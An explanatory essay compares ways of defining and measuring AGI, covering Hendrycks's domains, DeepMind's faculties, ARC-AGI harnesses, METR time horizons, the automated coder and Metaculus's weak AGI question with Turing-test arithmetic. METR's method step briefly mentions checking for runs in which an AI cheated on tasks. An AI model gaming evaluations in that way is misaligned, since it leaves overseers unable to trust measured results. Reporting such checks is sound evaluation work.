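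Few people would score 100 percent. A well-educated adult who is deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing, although deafness has nothing to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score describes someone who has mastered every dimension of the test, which is more than having a university degree. The scoring rules therefore set a higher bar than the definition does, and a system could match a typical graduate in every domain and still score well below 100 percent.

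Another dispute is over whether systems should be allowed to use tools. Testers switch off search for the common-sense questions but leave it on for questions about current affairs. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't form new memories may reread a long record of past events, and one that misremembers facts may look them up. They argue that such workarounds are inefficient, fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and make a system look more general than it is.

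Critics object that the line between a workaround and an ability is arbitrary. Testers let chatbots reason step by step in words before they answer, which uses their skill with language to make up for weaker logic. People also keep diaries and shopping lists to help them remember. A future AI might combine several parts that are useless alone but together think as well as a person, and it would fail the test if a tester disconnected one.

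Hendrycks and colleagues do allow extra parts, such as a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as it has new experiences. But they reject a system that only looks things up. This distinction makes more sense for a scientist who wants to know how a system works than for an employer, who mainly cares whether the assistant still remembers a client's instructions on Friday.

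A deeper objection is that the ten domains are based on human abilities. Factor analysis groups abilities that vary together from one person to the next, and abilities may group quite differently in machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. That combination would be very unusual in a person, because people learn mathematics by remembering their lessons. GPT-5 learned its mathematics during training and has retained almost nothing since. An exam that is a good sign of wider ability in a student may therefore be a much weaker sign of it in a model.

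The paper's reply is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy. Testing many narrow abilities separately also partly answers the objection, since testers don't have to assume that a system good at one ability is good at related ones. The objection is a bigger problem for the coherence-based score. Fourati argues that a gap in one ability should drag down the total because abilities depend on each other, but most of the evidence for this dependence comes from studies of people. AI systems have become extremely good at mathematics despite poor long-term memory, so the dependence seems to be weaker in machines, at least for some abilities.

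### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, among them Legg and Morris, published their own list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name Hendrycks's definition as one of several earlier efforts, and say that such efforts don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Their list also has ten headings, which they call faculties:

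| Faculty | An example |
|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising a speaker by voice |
| Generation | Speaking, typing, moving a mouse |
| Attention | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a valid conclusion from premises |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back an impulse, switching approach |
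| Problem solving | Finding a solution in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Responding suitably in a social situation |

The last two faculties combine several of the others. Both lists draw on the psychology of human abilities but divide the mind quite differently. Burnell and colleagues have no separate headings for mathematics and speed, which are two of Hendrycks's ten domains. They measure speed across all the faculties, since it also depends on hardware and the network. They give attention, metacognition and social cognition a heading each, while Hendrycks's list spreads social skills over several domains. A system's profile therefore depends partly on which list the tester uses. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and think some aspects of human thinking probably won't be relevant to machines.

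They propose to measure a system in three stages:

1. Test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its profile.

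The sample should represent adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. This is a broader group than the skilled adults in "Levels of AGI", so the same percentile is usually a lower standard here, especially for specialised skills.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to investigate further because no sample contains the full range of human ability. They do not say which profile would count as AGI. A bad enough profile can show that a system is less general than people, but no profile is enough to show that a system is as general as people are.

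If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. They are related, so the true share is higher, but it can't be more than half and is probably much less. A question that set the bar at "better than the median in all ten faculties" would therefore require a machine to have a more even profile than most of the people in the comparison.

The Google DeepMind researchers disagree with Hendrycks about tools. They would test the whole system with whatever its developer has built in, because outsiders often don't know how a product works inside, the parts may be impossible to separate, and results for the model alone would not show how the product performs. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. At a minimum, they would let the people in the sample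 use the same tools. A system with an excellent digital notebook might therefore do well on their memory tests but get no points for memory storage from a tester who allows no outside aids.

The 2026 paper shows profiles for three invented systems and none for a real one, because many of the tests don't exist yet. The largest gaps are in learning, attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition. To fill them, Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to build a test for one of the five faculties and try it on leading models (Burnell and Kelly 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). The prizes came to $200,000, including four grand prizes of $25,000.

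According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the contest was meant to address a problem with general benchmarks, which mix recall with reasoning, so a high score may mean only that the model was trained on similar problems. That entrant built an "Optimizer Benchmark" for executive functions. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that people in the Kaggle community complained that one of the grand prize winners was "blatant AI slop", meaning careless machine-written work. This report is second-hand and covers a single entry, and the other winners may be much better. Still, a month is enough time to write a test and run some models on it, but very little time to give it to the large, representative sample of people needed to produce percentiles and a profile.

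### ARC-AGI and the speed of learning

Both lists score what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that this measures the wrong thing, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any known task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the puzzle tests that grew out of this idea. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Hendrycks and colleagues count such puzzles as part of on-the-spot reasoning, a domain worth 10 points, so a perfect result on them could earn only some of those points.

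The original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no special knowledge, and most people find them manageable. In the foundation's 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to ARC Prize (2024). Nobody reached the 85 percent required for the grand prize.

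The foundation replaced this test with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 because programs could solve too much of it by brute force, trying enormous numbers of possible rules until one fitted. ARC Prize says the new test has the same format but resists that approach. The foundation also tested the new puzzles on people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

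That version lasted about a year and a half. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the 2026 contest and that the best program, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the program ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not look up answers or use a large commercial model over the internet. Another result from the contest gives more reason to doubt that the puzzles test general intelligence. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained only on such puzzles, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. GPT-5 had scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier, although it could write essays and pass exams and the small model could not.

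In the first two versions, the solver has all the information from the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a collection of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could also refute a mathematical conjecture.

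OpenAI thought the test setup was partly to blame. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. One kept the model's private reasoning from earlier moves instead of discarding it. The other compressed the record of a long game so the model could continue. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

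ARC Prize now publishes results for two kinds of harness. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and the foundation uses it to compare companies on equal terms. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning in the way OpenAI described. The scores reported for the leading models of late 2026 are:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
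|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter raises the dispute about tools again, with larger numbers, because it gives a model a better memory of what it has just done. Whether the benchmark is nearly finished or has a fair way to go depends on whether that memory counts as part of the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the stricter view that it does not, and notes that the foundation revised five metrics after launch. There is also a good case for counting it. A person playing the games remembers earlier moves and the reasons for them, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage that no human player has. By December 2026, a model had reached 95 percent with one harness, but none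 had with the other.

The results also meet the foundation's standard of efficiency, at least when it is measured in actions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels, according to ARC Prize. It did this by turning each game into a short set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. On the standard harness, a run cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and about $48,000 at the medium setting, because Astra wasted fewer moves when it thought harder. The comparison with people would look very different if efficiency included money, or the amount of text and code a model had learned from before its first game.

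The foundation says that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and it doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. When AI closes the gap that one version measured, the foundation builds a new version. This is useful for research, but it means that a question about "the ARC-AGI benchmark" could refer to three different tests, on which the best scores a year ago would have been far apart. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether a system can come up with new ideas. Until now the tests have worked because ordinary people could do tasks that machines could not. Many people rarely have the kind of new idea that the foundation seems to have in mind, so a machine could do badly on ARC-AGI-4 and still do no worse than many people.

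## Setting the bar by work that people are paid for

A perfect score on a list of mental abilities would not prove that a system can do a job, because jobs also depend on colleagues, customers, equipment and the law. Some definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, therefore refer to paid work. Forecasters who use such a definition have to decide whether AI must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it.

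An AI may be able to do a job many years before or after it is widely used for that job. Suppose that in 2028 an AI handles the legal paperwork for house sales as well as a good lawyer in a controlled trial. The law requires a qualified person to check every file until 2032, and firms take until 2040 to hand over half of the work. A question about ability then resolves to 2028 and a question about use to 2040, even if the AI never changed in between. Ability usually comes first, but adoption doesn't prove ability, because a firm that wants to cut costs may replace its support staff with a chatbot that does the job worse.

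### Able to do the job, or doing it

Morris and colleagues prefer a definition based on ability, partly because law and custom can keep a capable system out of use. They argue that a definition based on use would also raise ethical and safety concerns, because someone would have to release a powerful system before anyone could determine whether it was AGI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise. If AI spreads in the same way, its effects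 will follow adoption, and no capability threshold will mark when they begin.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the charter's definition describes something important, but they call it a "category error" to test for it in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows AI to run large experiments on people. If society refuses, AI can't do the job, however capable it is. And when a machine makes a task cheap, the task accounts for less of the economy's value and workers move to other tasks, so "most economically valuable work" refers to a different set of tasks each decade. A question writer can deal with this last problem by using the list of jobs from a particular year.

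The medical example can also support Morris and colleagues. If only the law keeps an AI out of medical research, a government deciding whether to change the law would want to know that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that definitions based on impact give no warning, because nobody can apply them until the slow adoption process is over.

Some effects also need very little adoption. For example, a company can use its own AI to develop the next one without persuading customers to use either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had expected innovation to continue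 at human speed, but they allowed that they could be wrong about AI improving itself and recommended early warning systems for it. They added that such a process could start before AGI or long after it, so a definition of AGI would be a poor way to detect it.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. If he is right, a laboratory can't fully measure the ability to do a job, because the AI acquires part of that ability on the job. Ajeya Cotra, debating him, asks whether better AI might transfer skills from fields where training data is easy to collect. If it can, laboratory results would be a much better guide to performance at work.

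A small survey suggests that people can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree about its effects. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The specialists gave a median 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent. When asked to assume that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the groups moved to 20.5 and 18 percent, so assuming one capability result removed most of their disagreement about speed. They also disagreed about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' medians were above 18 percent and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent, and assuming a threefold acceleration did not close that gap.

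The better criterion therefore depends on what the forecast is for. Ability is a reasonable criterion for predicting whether AI will speed up its own development, because one company can put a new model to work almost at once. Predicting unemployment requires a measure of how much AI is used. Some definitions fall between the two, such as the one used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. That definition requires an AI to be on sale at a limited price but doesn't require employers to have bought it.

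### Freelance projects

Toner (2026) would replace "AGI" with the specific milestone someone expects to change things, such as fully automated AI research. The Remote Labor Index, METR's time horizon and the "automated coder" can all serve as narrower targets.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, attempts each project. Its score is the share of projects where its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, compared with about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

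The index is closer to paid work than any test of mental abilities, because it uses the standard that a paying client would apply. It still measures ability, since an AI can score well without anyone hiring it. Freelance projects also start with a brief and end with a delivery, unlike many jobs. A nurse or an office manager, for example, spends much of the day on problems that nobody wrote down beforehand.

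Each project either passes or fails, so the score doesn't show how close the failures were. The research group Epoch AI marks its tests in more detail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore do about two-thirds of what an employer asks for and still not produce work that the employer would accept.

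You also can't tell from a score of 41 percent whether hiring the AI would save money. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project and an AI charges $20, and a client tries the AI first and pays the freelancer whenever the AI fails. If checking the AI's work costs $50, the average cost is 20 + 50 + 0.59 × 500 = $365, so the client saves money. If checking costs $250, the average cost is $565, which is more than the freelancer charges. The AI is equally capable in both cases. The index doesn't measure the cost of checking, which is one of the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

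The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is about four doublings in 13 months. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 percent. A forecaster has to guess how hard the remaining projects are, and they are probably harder than the ones AI can already do. A question about the index should specify the effort setting, since a developer can choose the setting that gives the best score.

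### The length of a task

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. It expresses an AI's ability as the length of task the AI can complete at a given success rate, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Collect more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score.
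2. Pay skilled professionals to do them as quickly as possible, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, use an expert's estimate instead.
3. Let the AI try each task six times, and check for runs in which it cheated.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter standard.

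METR fits a logistic curve. If p is the chance of success, t the human time for a task and h the 50 percent horizon, the curve can be written as:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

The number b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The odds of success on a three-hour task are then 12/3, or 4 to 1, so the 80 percent horizon is three hours. If b is 0.5, the 80 percent horizon is only 45 minutes, although the 50 percent horizon is still 12 hours. A question that doesn't state the success rate could therefore have two very different answers. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one reliably. With b at 1, that horizon would be about seven minutes.

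A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

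An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every eight-hour day of work, even in software. METR compares the AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer in the first week, rather than with an experienced employee who knows the code and the people who wrote it. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ greatly. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

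The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship is more regular beyond 30 minutes, so it is safer to extrapolate from a horizon of several hours.

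### Eight hours at 80 percent

In spring 2026, LEAP asked when an AI would achieve 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result for an early preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is 2.58 times as long, or about 1.4 doublings. The date at which a steady trend would reach it depends on the doubling time:

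| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.9 months | Early October 2026 |
| 4 months | 5.5 months | Late October 2026 |
| 4.5 months | 6.2 months | Mid-November 2026 |
| 7 months | 9.6 months | Late February 2027 |

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in its April update, and METR's results from November suggest 3.6 months.

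Most of the experts presumably answered before the Mythos result came out, but this explains little of the difference. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months, the trend would still have reached eight hours in autumn 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would require a doubling time of around 20 months. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was much closer to the old trend, at 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months from the survey's starting point. Together, the two medians imply that the experts expected a sharp slowdown soon after 2026, although the median answers to two questions need not fit a single curve.

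So far there is no sign of one. METR released its next major round of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but it does not give the success rate. If the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, the 80 percent horizon is above eight hours as long as the two differ by less than a factor of five. The trend also supports this, since doubling every 3.6 months from the Mythos result would give about 11 hours by 20 November. AI has therefore probably passed the eight-hour mark already, more than three years before the median expert's date.

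People could still disagree about how to resolve the LEAP question. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and the November round added much longer tasks. The trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, so the answer could depend on which version of the test the judge uses.

The November round also included work that a computer can't score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was unsurprised by the results. A longer time horizon is thus good evidence of progress on well-specified software tasks but much weaker evidence about jobs that depend on judgement.

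### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder by a hypothetical decision instead of a test score. An AI qualifies if it is so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It can qualify without any layoffs, because the company might still gain a great deal from having its engineers work with AI.

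This definition accounts for cost, speed and reliability, because the company would weigh all of them. But it covers only one kind of work at a few unusual companies. It is also hard to tell when the definition has been met, since no company has to make the choice. A judge would have to rely on what managers say they would do, and managers may have reasons to exaggerate.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The same update lowered the estimated 80 percent time horizon such an AI would need from three years of work to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Even so, at that rate Mythos's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would not reach a working year of 2,000 hours until mid-2029. The group's model can produce earlier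 dates because it allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this assumption could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The group came to share some of these doubts. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and gave the most weight to the speed-up.

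A simple version of that method treats the gain from AI as growing exponentially. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months. Other estimates of the speed-up give quite different dates:

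| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest figure in a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic employees' own estimates in April | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Estimates from employees of an AI company are probably too high. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered the chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. As the AI Futures Project made clear in August, all these forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

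The group's latest update, on 10 November 2026, focuses on a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave an even chance of this happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably happen in 2027. Since AI research involves a lot of programming, their forecast suggests an automated coder by then as well. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

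METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent. METR had unusually good access, so it is reasonable to update a forecast on its result. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Every AI-designed test in METR's November round also failed, which is another reason for caution about 2027 because designing useful tests is a normal part of a researcher's job.

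A question about the automated coder would probably depend on the same kind of evidence. The people who know whether AI has become more valuable than a company's engineers work at that company, which may have commercial reasons to keep the answer secret.

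## Writing a short list of tests: Metaculus on weakly general AI

A question writer can avoid relying on a company's private evidence by naming a few public tests and requiring one system to pass them all. Metaculus opened such a question, the weak AGI question, in January 2020. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when someone would build, test and publicly announce a system that passes all the tests. The username "Anthony" presumably belongs to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus. The question was still open in late July 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and 682 comments.

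### Four tests for one system

A copy of the question from March 2023, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four things the system must be able to do:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
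2. Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading. Winogrande, a larger set of similar problems, would do.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system may use only images of the exam pages. In 2016 this standard meant a score of 600 out of 800.
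4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

This was a sensible list in early 2020, when the best public language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, could write a plausible paragraph but soon drifted off topic. The four tests require very different abilities. A conversation with a judge can turn to any topic, and an SAT page mixes words, equations and diagrams.

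Grammar alone can't solve Winograd problems, although they look trivial. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", the word "it" refers to the piano. If "wide" becomes "narrow", it refers to the door. A reader has to know something about pianos and doors to see why.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was famously hard for programs that learn by trial and error. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no feedback. DeepMind's 2015 system, which learned dozens of Atari games, scored zero on this one.

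The question also requires a "unified" system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. The author wanted to exclude a package of four specialist programs.

According to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. That is doubtful for the mathematics, since by definition about three-quarters of students score below the 75th percentile, and for the Turing test, since real people often fail to convince the judge that they are human.

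### School mathematics and common sense

The models of late 2026 can almost certainly do SAT mathematics, since they can prove new theorems. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700, a hundred points above the 2016 standard. OpenAI gave the model images only for questions that needed them, so the result did not quite meet the condition. Current models routinely read images of whole pages.

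The March 2023 copy of the question also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, although its developer may use other mathematics problems that are clearly different. Other quotations of the question omit this limit and end with the images of the exam pages. Metaculus may have dropped the limit, but it is unclear when or why, or whether it still applies.

Hardly anyone could show that a leading model meets the limit on SAT exams in its training data, though a judge could check the rest of the condition in an afternoon. The College Board, which runs the SAT, has published full practice exams online for free, so a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen them, along with many worked solutions. Only the developer could check how many exams the data contains, and it would have to decide whether to count half an exam or a forum thread about one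 question. AI companies rarely disclose their training data in that much detail, and training a new model without SAT exams just to settle the question would be expensive.

The limit is useful because it guards against memorised answers. Newly written problems would do this more easily, but the question specifies exams from a fixed period. This keeps the standard from changing while the question is open, but it also means the exams have had years to spread across the internet.

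The Winograd condition is easier to check, but the evidence people cite that it has been met is weaker than it looks. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that GPT-3 met this condition. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports scores of about 89 percent on the original Winograd problems, just below the threshold, and about 78 percent on Winogrande, well below it. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on Winogrande in 2023.

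Each Winogrande problem has two possible answers, so a system that guesses gets half of them right. A system that knew the answers to 80 percent of the problems and guessed the rest would score 90 percent. GPT-4's result corresponds to knowing 75 percent. Later models read much better and have very probably passed the threshold. However, the problems are public, so a strict judge might ask whether a set that models have trained on still counts as "robust".

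### A Turing test without its prize

The Loebner Prize began in 1991. After the first contest, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) argued that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. By 2005 the silver medal was worth $25,000, according to *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005), and Stern believed that no entrant had ever got past bronze.

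A 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, describes the format of the finals up to 2018. Each final had four judges, four chatbots, four people and four rounds. In each round, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one chatbot and one person by instant message. A chatbot that fooled half the judges would win silver. Mitsuku, which won bronze in 2018, fell far short of that. The organisers ran a very different contest without judges in 2019 and then ended the prize. The question seems to refer to the earlier format, which was last used in 2018, before the question opened.

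The wording allows for this because it requires passing a test "of the type" that would win silver, not winning the medal itself. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), did depend on the medal. Its five forecasters had a median date of July 2031, although the contest had not taken place since 2019. Administrators resolved the question as Ambiguous in March 2025.

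It is still not clear what counts as passing. The 2023 post points out that even a chatbot that imitated a person perfectly would sometimes fail to win silver by chance. If the four judges can't tell it from a person, each has a 50 percent chance of choosing it as the human. The chance that at least two do so, as silver requires, is 11/16, or about 69 percent, so the chatbot would fail in almost a third of contests.

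The same calculation works for real systems. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then decide which was the person. If four Loebner judges were as easy to fool, and decided independently, the systems would have these chances of silver:

| System | How often judges chose it as the human | Chance of fooling at least two of four judges |
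|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a humanlike character | 73% | 94% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing the same character | 56% | 77% |
| A perfect imitation (invented) | 50% | 69% |
| ELIZA, a program from 1966 | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 20% |

A single medal would therefore prove little, since even ELIZA would win nearly one contest in four. The word "reliably" is meant to rule out such lucky wins, but the question doesn't say how often a system must win. If it means nine contests out of ten, judges would have to choose the system as the human about 68 percent of the time, so it would have to seem more human than the people it competes with. GPT-4.5 did seem more human than its competitors in five-minute conversations.

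The dispute is over whether the system would also pass in a Loebner final, where each round lasts five times as long. Metaculus's administrators noted that judges in earlier contests had asked chatbots Winograd questions, and said they read the condition as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. The 2023 post calls this the hardest of the four conditions because a judge trying to expose a chatbot can look for a weak point and keep asking about it.

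Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found strong evidence that the length of a test affects its result. With no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants typically took more than five minutes to decide, so shorter tests may have ended too early. But the experiment used GPT-4, which is several generations old. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also objects to prompts that tell a model to play a character. It argues that tests using these prompts measure how well the deception works, and that short tests show only that AI can pass a very simple version of the Turing test.

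Newer evidence favours the machines. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that the Finnish language and culture would expose a model. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model passed by the study's own criterion. But the sample is small, and the result is compatible with judges identifying the machine about two times in three. At that rate, a model would win silver in about 41 percent of contests, too few to count as reliable.

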